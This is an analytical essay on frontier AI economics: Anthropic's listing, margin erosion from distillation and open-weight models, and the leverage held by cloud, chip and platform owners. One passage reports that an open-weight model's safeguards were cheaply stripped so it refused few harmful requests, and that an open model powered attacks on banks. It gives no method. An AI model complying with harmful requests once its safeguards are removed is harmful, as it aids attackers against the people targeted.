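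On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics called it "not a safe AI company" in a joint statement. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its dropped pause commitment. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They all distrust Anthropic but probably disagree about what it should do instead.

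Amodei's essay, published twelve days after the statement, addresses this charge. He admits mistakes and repeats that leading speeds up the field, but argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy as a whole. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected in September that the man proposing a slowdown ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that bound everyone equally could help the leader keep its place, which doesn't make it a bad policy but is a good reason for someone else to design it.

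### What a stock market listing changes

The listing raised $81 billion, although some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also allowed to sell under the prospectus. More cash should make delay easier. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so any pressure from them must come mainly through the share price. A low price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares, which matters to a company that competes for researchers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

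Investors did not react badly to the first delay. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or liked the prospect of rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. One morning's trading doesn't show how they would react to a six-month delay.

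Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal protection if they choose caution. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

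Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows it to be cautious but doesn't require much caution. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit, for example if customers drift to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so they offer little precedent. Anthropic's board could also decide that staying at the frontier is itself the public benefit, which is close to what the company has argued since 2023.

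## The view that thin developer profits slow the frontier or make it less safe

The arguments so far assume that leading developers keep earning good margins. Other people expect those margins to shrink, because rivals match each new model within months and sell something similar for much less. Some of them think developers would then stop paying for ever larger training runs, which would slow the frontier. Others think developers would keep racing with less money and spend less on safety.

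### How developers lose their margins

A model earns the most while no other model can do the same work. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that this period can be short. Once a rival catches up, the developer has to cut its price or release a better model.

Rivals catch up partly because each release shows them what is possible. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors then knew that the approach worked. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

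Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower still needs a base model but avoids much of the trial and error. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Even at an assumed $1 per exchange, that would cost about $16 million, while Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Gertz and Kilcrease think it is unclear how much low-cost followers depend on distillation that breaks the stronger developer's terms of service. If they depend on it heavily, better detection of fraudulent accounts would keep a model profitable for longer.

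Open-weight models also push prices down. Any cloud company can download one and rent it out, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of computing. Alderson, in *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, expects the margin on plain inference to head towards zero for this reason. Developers of closed models can add to the pressure by charging similar prices. Alderson notes that xAI priced Grok 4.5 at $6 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), about the same as hosts charged for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

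Application firms also reduce frontier developers' profits by sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a frontier model and finds that a model at a tenth of the price can handle 80% of the work. If it moves that work, its bill falls to $28, of which the frontier developer receives $20. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, already does this. Its co-founder Andy Fang said that it gave lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese-language site 华侨网 summarised in July 2026.

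### Repaying a training run in six months

As an invented example, suppose a developer spends $6 billion training a model. The model brings in $1 billion a month and costs $400 million a month to run, which leaves a gross profit of $600 million a month.

| How long the model keeps its price | Total gross profit | After repaying the $6bn |
|---|---|---|
| Full price for 18 months | $10.8bn | $4.8bn left |
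| Full price for 6 months, then no sales | $3.6bn | $2.4bn short |
| Full price for 6 months, then half price for 12 | $4.8bn | $1.2bn short |

Halving the price cuts monthly gross profit by more than half, from $600 million to $100 million, because the cost of running the model stays the same.

To repay a $6 billion training run in six months, the developer would need a gross profit of $1 billion a month, compared with $333 million if it had eighteen months. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would earn between $14 billion and $29 billion of gross profit in six months, enough to repay the run more than twice over. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's sales and the same margins could not repay it in that time. Short product lives may therefore push smaller developers out of the frontier well before they stop the leader from recovering its training costs.

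The example also shows why a developer with thin profits might hurry. If a rival's model will arrive on a fixed date, an extra month of safety testing costs $600 million, which is a sixth of what the developer's model earns in six months but only an eighteenth of what it earns in eighteen. A follower that copies by distillation, however, needs the finished model's answers and can't begin until the model is on sale, so waiting delays the copying as well as the income. The pressure to release early comes mainly from rivals developing comparable models at their own pace.

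### Prices, use and the gap to the frontier

Gertz and Kilcrease cite an estimate that open-weight models had about 30% of the market for general-purpose models and cost about 90% less than closed equivalents. If the 30% is a share of usage, open-weight models would account for only about 4% of spending. They can therefore be widely used without taking much of the revenue, though they also force closed developers to charge less than they otherwise would.

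The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advocates for open models, but the scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That ranking probably overstates their popularity in the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are likely to be comparing prices. Large companies often buy a closed model through a cloud contract instead, and OpenRouter's figures don't include those purchases.

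Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones run from about three months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

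These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better indicate how it will perform on unfamiliar work. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Still, a lag of this size is much closer to the six months in the example than to the eighteen.

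### American firms that switched

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of their committees' seven-month investigation into why American companies adopt Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the finding that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairmen also write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised compute. An American developer that has to recover its training costs is then competing on price with companies that, for now, don't have to recover theirs.

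Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives more detail from the investigation. Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handled roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, although it counted any that cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The chairmen warn of dependence on China, but these answers suggest that DoorDash's dependence was still fairly limited.

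Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, which affects how much money is available at the frontier. When Spellbook moved its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, the money still went to a frontier developer. When a company downloads a free model instead, no model developer receives that money, and the company and its cloud host share the saving.

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up of about 25 people that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, shows how strong the incentive to switch to cheaper models can be. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic was the company's largest expense, above payroll. Lindy moved to DeepSeek's V4 model on an American host. Škvorc reports in the company's own account, *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, that costs fell by about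 90% on the traffic it moved.

Lindy had to move its traffic gradually and watch whether customers stayed. Škvorc describes how another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, passed Lindy's tests and then failed with real users, and how the same model scored differently depending on which company hosted it. But Crivello would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Claude and DeepSeek are therefore close to commodities for Lindy's purposes.

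Cursor went further and trained its own model. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍 reports an employee's claim that Cursor once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then launched a competing product, Claude Code, while Cursor was reportedly losing money on model costs. Cursor responded with its Kimi-based Composer models and said its own work made up more than 85% of Composer 2.5.

In August 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) announced that the deal would give it the computing power to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run. An important customer of one frontier developer had become part of another, so in this case the squeeze on margins intensified the race.

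The House chairmen want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing. This might reduce the use of Chinese models, but it would do little for the margins of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would face a subsidised competitor at home as well.

### Whether copying stalls the frontier

Gertz and Kilcrease argue that frontier development could stall if followers can quickly copy a frontier model at much lower cost, because the leading developers would then have little commercial reason to spend huge sums on the next one. In the extreme case, which economists have also modelled, every rival learns of every finding immediately and nobody gains by being first. Gertz and Kilcrease add that development could also stall if most customers settle for models that do about 80% as well for 10% of the price, leaving too few buyers to fund frontier models.

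If the leading developer stopped advancing, its followers would probably slow down too. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's acceleration often speeds up its competitors because they learn from what it does. By the same reasoning, they would have less to learn from a leader that stopped.

So far, investment has grown despite the copying. By Raschka's measure, several of the main open-weight models released since 2024 were only two to six months behind the frontier at release. Over the same period, the leading developers' spending on compute grew enormously, and Anthropic's revenue grew even faster. Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares two weeks after Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro free to download. Evidently, a lead of a few months has been enough to make frontier models worth paying for.

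According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up with what customers wanted a few months ago. The investor Tomasz Tunguz observes that the price of the smartest models keeps rising even as cheaper ones become good enough for most uses. DoorDash fits this pattern, since it still pays Anthropic for the hardest tasks.

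This protects margins only while frontier models keep improving. Alderson, who expects plain inference to earn almost nothing, is still wary of betting against the leading labs, because their next models could make the current ones look outdated. If improvements became smaller, followers would catch up and customers would have less reason to pay extra. A stall therefore seems most likely after progress has slowed for some other reason, and thin margins would then deepen the slowdown.

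### Whether squeezed developers take more risks

Thin margins could make AI less safe by increasing the proportional gain from cutting safeguards that customers don't notice. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take up between 5% and 16% of the computing needed to run leading models. In the earlier example of the law firm, the developer paid $20 for computing. If $2 of that went to safeguards, removing them would raise its gross profit by 10%, from $20 to $22, when it could charge $40. At the squeezed price of $25, the same saving would raise its gross profit by 40%, from $5 to $7.

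Developers would be even more tempted to save money on safety if their competitors had already done so. But Arbel and Tokson doubt that ordinary competition has to work this way. They think it would leave companies time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued, and they blame the damage to safety mainly on politicians who treat AI as a race against China. Their argument depends on courts holding developers responsible for harm, and Gertz and Kilcrease consider the law on that highly uncertain.

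There is little direct evidence that thin margins have made any developer less careful. Gertz and Kilcrease report that Chinese models tend to have weaker safety standards than leading American ones, though they warn that the data are limited. Chinese developers sell at low prices, but they also work under different laws and with state support, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of thin margins.

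A developer short of income may also turn to sources of revenue that create new risks. Alderson notes that OpenAI has introduced advertising, while Anthropic has ruled it out. Advertisers pay for users' attention, which gives a company a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot even when that does them no good. OpenAI's huge loss in 2025 makes financial need a plausible motive. However, Alderson says ChatGPT has at least a billion monthly users, and even a very profitable company might want to sell advertising to an audience that large.

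Alderson also suggests that developers could respond by offering their best models only inside their own managed products instead of selling direct access to them. This would not involve slower research or weaker safeguards. Customers would find it harder to substitute a cheaper model, and followers would find it harder to collect answers for distillation. The developer would keep control of how people used the model, but outside researchers would probably have fewer ways to test it.

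### Three developers that needed a larger company

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all trained their own large models. In 2024, each licensed its technology to a much larger company, which also hired the developer's leaders.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but its chatbot, Pi, brought in very little money. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to sell Inflection's models through its cloud. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

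Adept was building agents that could operate ordinary software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of its team, and licensed its models and some of its data. Adept said that continuing to build both its own general models and its product would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

Character.AI ran a popular service in which people talked to invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired back its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with some of their researchers, and licensed its models non-exclusively. Press reports valued the deal at about $2.7 billion. Most of the staff stayed, and the service began to rely more on other developers' models.

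Training costs hurt these companies more than cheap copies did, since the strongest open-weight rivals came later. Their history supports the claim that developers without enough income leave the frontier, but it offers little evidence that the frontier then slows, because many of their researchers continued similar work at richer companies. Shazeer, for example, became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini.

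Of the three, Character.AI also comes closest to being an example of a developer taking on risky customers. Many of its users were teenagers, and several families sued after their children came to serious harm. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. It might have sought the same young audience even if it had had plenty of money, so its case doesn't show that financial pressure led it to take on these users.

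### Less power for developers, less control over models

If followers quickly copy every model, no developer can easily get far enough ahead to control the most capable AI. Gertz and Kilcrease see some value in spreading powerful AI among several owners for this reason. Downloadable models also protect customers, because a developer can't raise the price of a model that customers already run themselves or cut off their access to it.

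This benefit is smaller if the power moves to other companies. The three start-ups' leaders and many of their researchers went to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which were already far more powerful than the start-ups. Alderson expects suppliers of chips, memory and electricity to get much of the money that developers lose. Users would gain from lower prices, but the industry could remain highly concentrated.

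Open weights carry a safety risk because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny cites a case from the House investigation in which the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was changed so that it refused between 3% and 6% of harmful requests, down from roughly 95%. Making the change cost an estimated $4,400. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend an account or repair a weakness, but nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. This also makes open-weight models hard to regulate.

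The House chairmen connect this with the delay of Claude Mythos. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos's skill at cyberattacks about five months later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind the closed frontier. On either estimate, defenders had about half a year before a similar ability was free to download.

The chairmen also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A determined attacker might have carried out the attacks with a closed model, but the model's developer would have had a chance to notice.

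For most work, such as summarising support calls or sorting email, it matters little if users remove a model's safeguards, and cheap models that nobody controls are a benefit. The balance of benefit and risk changes when models have abilities that let a small group do great damage, because the developers' loss of power doesn't protect the people that group attacks. Defenders can prepare only in the months between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight equivalent, and the copying that thins developers' profits also keeps that period short.

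## The view that owners of distribution, cloud and chips end up in charge

A developer has to buy computing power and reach customers, however much it earns. Nvidia supplies most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds, and Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly every smartphone. People who hold this view expect these companies to decide how quickly developers can train models and on what terms they can sell them. Developers' own profit margins would then matter much less.

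### What each owner could demand

A phone or browser sends people to one service unless they pick another, and many never do. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court records from the American antitrust case against Google. A company that controls a default could make a developer cut its price or finish a new model in time for the next phone. It could also insist on stricter safeguards, since parents would complain to the phone maker if its assistant harmed a child. Owners don't always use this power. In January 2026 three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove xAI's chatbot Grok from their app stores after it produced sexualised images of real people. Grok stayed in both stores, though xAI restricted the feature.

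Cloud companies have a different advantage because businesses already hold accounts with them and have approved their security and contracts. The share of Anthropic's revenue coming through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could demand a larger cut, new models on the day of release, or the right to withdraw a model that misbehaves.

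Scarce compute gives suppliers more direct influence over developers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling for capacity after unexpected demand for two of its products, Claude Code and Cowork. A supplier can then ask for long contracts or serve a favoured developer first. It could also refuse to host a training run until outside experts had tested the developer's previous model. Developers would find this safeguard harder to evade than most, but the supplier would lose sales by imposing it.

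Shareholders with votes or a board seat can press for faster growth or oppose a risky release, and those without votes can still decline to invest more.

Revenue shares work differently, because the partner gets paid before the developer has covered its costs. Suppose a developer takes in $100, spends $50 serving customers and owes a partner 20% of revenue. The partner receives $20 and the developer keeps $30. If competition then cuts revenue to $70 while the cost of serving customers stays the same, the partner's income falls by 30%, to $14, and the developer's falls by 80%, to $6. The partner also loses money whenever the developer delays a release, and it pays nothing towards the testing done in that time. It therefore has a reason to want the model released early, unless it fears for its own reputation.

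### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, sells its models and is its largest supplier of computing. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

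The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | some products only through Microsoft's cloud | any cloud, usually Microsoft's first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | exclusive | non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until experts confirm AGI | 20% of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |
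| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models | none |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The 2025 terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI quickly, or to say that it had, because its payments to Microsoft would then end. They also limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it built AGI from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI said the limit was far above the size of the leading systems at the time. In April, OpenAI announced that its payments no longer depended on technical progress, which removed that incentive to hurry. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets this change as the end of the old AGI clause.

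Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion and Microsoft's stake at about 27%. If the cap counts only payments under the new terms, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of sales and would then keep all further revenue. Microsoft has given up control over where OpenAI sells but kept a large claim on its income and value. OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

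### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic buys from all three of the largest clouds, so no single one can cut it off completely. In return, it has accepted unusually firm contracts. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). This averages roughly $35 billion a year over the contracts, though payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks compute contracts across the industry and lists no other buyer whose contracts are non-cancellable, though OpenAI's terms are mostly unknown.

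These minimums don't force Anthropic to train quickly, because it could pause a training run and use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. Holding back a finished model would be harder, because Anthropic would lose sales while its bills stayed the same.

Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes their conditions, based on the prospectus. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Google can defer that further money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

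Both sets of conditions reward growth. If a long safety delay reduced sales, Anthropic could also lose some of Google's money. This pressure looks weak for now, since Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets so far and had drawn none of Google's extra $20 billion by the end of June. It also has far more cash than Google is offering. The same conditions would matter much more to a developer short of money. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the figures are blacked out in the version of the contract Anthropic published, so it is unknown how close the company is to missing a target.

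Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so neither can outvote the founders. The agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would therefore probably lose more from a collapse in Anthropic's value than from a cancelled contract. That could make it favour fast growth, or caution if it came to fear a disaster.

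### Renting computing from a rival

SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and also rents Anthropic a large amount of computing capacity. SpaceX's and Anthropic's prospectuses give different figures for the deal.

| | SpaceX's prospectus | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn once SpaceX delivers everything |
| Runs until | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Total | about $45bn, if it runs for three years | up to $120.5bn |
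| Ending it | either side, with 90 days' notice | the same, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

SpaceX filed first, so Anthropic probably ordered more capacity in the months between the two documents. Both documents include the most important term, that either company can leave with three months' notice. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to spend the full $120.5 billion, but it also can't count on keeping the capacity until 2029.

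At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX's capacity would cost nearly as much as all the compute Anthropic used in an average month of the third quarter. SpaceX, a rival, could start to take some of it back from about April 2027. It might do so if xAI needed the chips for a large training run, or it could threaten to in order to raise the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has endorsed slower AI development and could in principle make safeguards a condition of supply, though Anthropic would have good reason to suspect a competitor's motives.

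SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by leaving its deal with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. That money can also pay for xAI's next models, so by buying the computing it needs to stay ahead, Anthropic is helping to fund a company that wants to overtake it.

### Apple and Gemini

Apple controls one of the most valuable routes to consumers but has no frontier model of its own. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud. Neither company published a price, but earlier press reports had put it at about $1 billion a year.

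If that figure is right, Apple pays Google about a twentieth as much for a frontier model as Google paid Apple in 2022 to be its default search engine. The two payments are for different things, and search advertising was already a mature business. Still, the comparison suggests that a distribution owner can earn much more from access to its customers than a developer can earn from supplying it with a model.

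Apple had a choice of suppliers, which probably kept the price down. It had offered ChatGPT through its assistant Siri since late 2024, reportedly without paying OpenAI, and could also have asked Anthropic. Google supplies the technology, but Apple decides what users see, when a feature is ready and what Siri may do with someone's messages or calendar. If Apple were unhappy with Gemini's safety or price, it could look for another supplier when the agreement ended, and most users might never notice the change.

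### Nvidia and circular financing

Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. That plan didn't become a binding contract, and Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. In November 2025 Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. As part of the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips.

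People call this circular financing, because a supplier's money returns to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At the 73% gross margin Nvidia reported in late 2025, the chips cost $2.7 billion to make. If Nvidia couldn't have sold them to anyone else, it has in effect paid $2.7 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. In a shortage it probably could have sold them, and then the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

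Nvidia also supports its customers in other ways. It owns shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips to AI developers. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This makes it safer for CoreWeave to buy chips before it has found customers for them.

Broadcom, which helps Google design and make its AI chips, goes further and lets Anthropic defer rent. Rijo describes an agreement that lets Anthropic issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes instead of paying rent on chips in cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

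Circular financing lets developers train larger models before customers have paid for them. This probably speeds up the race, and it ties suppliers' finances to the developers' success. If demand fell short, Nvidia could lose sales and the value of the shares it holds in developers at the same time. Gertz and Kilcrease add that these deals may further concentrate an already concentrated industry. The deals don't give Nvidia an obvious reason to slow anyone down, since it earns money from every developer that keeps buying.

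### What the FTC found, and what has changed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, used its legal powers to obtain confidential documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff learned from documents submitted up to September 2024, and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

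The staff found that the cloud companies had significant ownership stakes and some revenue-sharing rights. Some also had exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to be consulted, or possible influence through board seats. These rights varied between partnerships, so the findings don't mean that every cloud company could direct its developer. At least some of the companies had recognised that a cloud partner might one day buy the developer outright.

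The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called circular spending. Long commitments and software built for one company's chips could make it hard for developers to switch to another cloud. The cloud companies could see sensitive information, including how the developers built models, their finances and how much customers used their products. The staff warned that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also develop AI, could use this information to compete with their partners.

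The FTC report came out at the end of the Biden administration, but Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treats its findings on the power of cloud companies as relevant to the incoming leadership, some of whom published statements alongside the FTC report.

Exclusivity has weakened a good deal since then. OpenAI can sell through any cloud and has signed a $300 billion computing contract with Oracle. Amazon, which once invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI, has contracts with the two worth $248 billion in total, according to AIStockWire. Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX to its suppliers.

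The financial ties have become much larger. The FTC listed Amazon's investment in Anthropic as $8 billion and Google's as $2.55 billion. Amazon has since raised its total to $18 billion, and Google's March purchase alone was about four times its earlier investment. A developer that spreads its orders over several clouds depends less on any one of them, but it still depends on a small group of companies with similar reasons to want it to grow.

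### Companies that can afford to lose money on models

Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, the Google division that includes Search, YouTube and Android made an operating profit of $33.5 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's total spending in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's operating profit in the 2025 quarter was $20.5 billion, almost entirely from advertising. Neither company needs its models to be profitable on their own if the models improve its advertising or keep people using its services.

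Profits from their other businesses let these owners wait to release AI products. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't release it widely, partly because wrong answers could have damaged its reputation. Meanwhile, it kept earning money from search. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google's search profits had let it wait only while nobody threatened its search business.

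The same profits allow an incumbent to outspend or undercut its rivals. Suppose an independent developer earns $20 billion a year of gross profit from its models and spends it all on training. An incumbent with $120 billion of annual profit from advertising could sell a similar model at cost for years, giving up $20 billion a year, or a sixth of its profit. A developer that had to match that price would lose its whole training budget.

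Meta did something close to this when it let people download its Llama models for free. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that doing so didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business. Other developers still had to compete with the free models.

Some companies can fund AI development from their other businesses, which weakens the argument that thin margins would stall progress at the frontier. If copying wiped out the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google could still use its other income to pay for larger models, and might have more reason to do so with its rivals in trouble. Fewer companies would then be developing frontier models.

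Investors set some limits on AI spending. Meta's shares fell by about 11% in a day in October 2025 after it raised its spending plans, but other shareholders couldn't make the company change course because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Even Google planned to raise outside money for its AI build-out, Axios reported, so its advertising income doesn't cover the full cost.

### Whether a distribution owner wants a faster race

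Apple probably gains more from having several good suppliers than from any of them moving faster. If Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT were equally good, Apple could make them compete for its business and keep most of what customers paid. If one developer pulled far ahead, Apple would have to accept its terms or sell phones with a worse assistant. Apple therefore has an interest in followers catching up, but not necessarily in the leader moving faster.

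Apple's behaviour so far fits this view. In March 2025 it postponed a more personal version of Siri because it wasn't reliable enough. Its iPhone revenue still reached a record in the last quarter of that year. Few developers could miss such a public AI deadline with so little harm to their business.

Apple could still come to want faster progress. People might replace their phones sooner to get better AI, or leave Apple for a rival's assistant. They might also eventually use AI through another device, such as the hardware OpenAI is developing, and need a phone less. Apple may therefore stay patient only as long as it keeps its customers, much as Google did.

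Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have a stronger commercial reason than Apple to encourage the race, even if their own models are behind. They rent out computing, so every larger training run can bring them revenue, whichever developer wins. But they could also earn that revenue from more customers using existing models, and contracts they have already signed protect much of their income if training slows for a few months.

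### When developers can set the terms

Developers with the best models have more power than this view suggests. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and added Claude to some of its own Copilot products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Google finances Anthropic and sells Claude, even though Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Both companies would presumably prefer customers to use models the companies control, but customers asked for others and could have got them elsewhere.

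Claude Mythos is an even clearer example. Anthropic gave early access to chosen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. For about two months, several of the world's largest owners of chips, clouds and distribution could use Anthropic's strongest model only on its terms.

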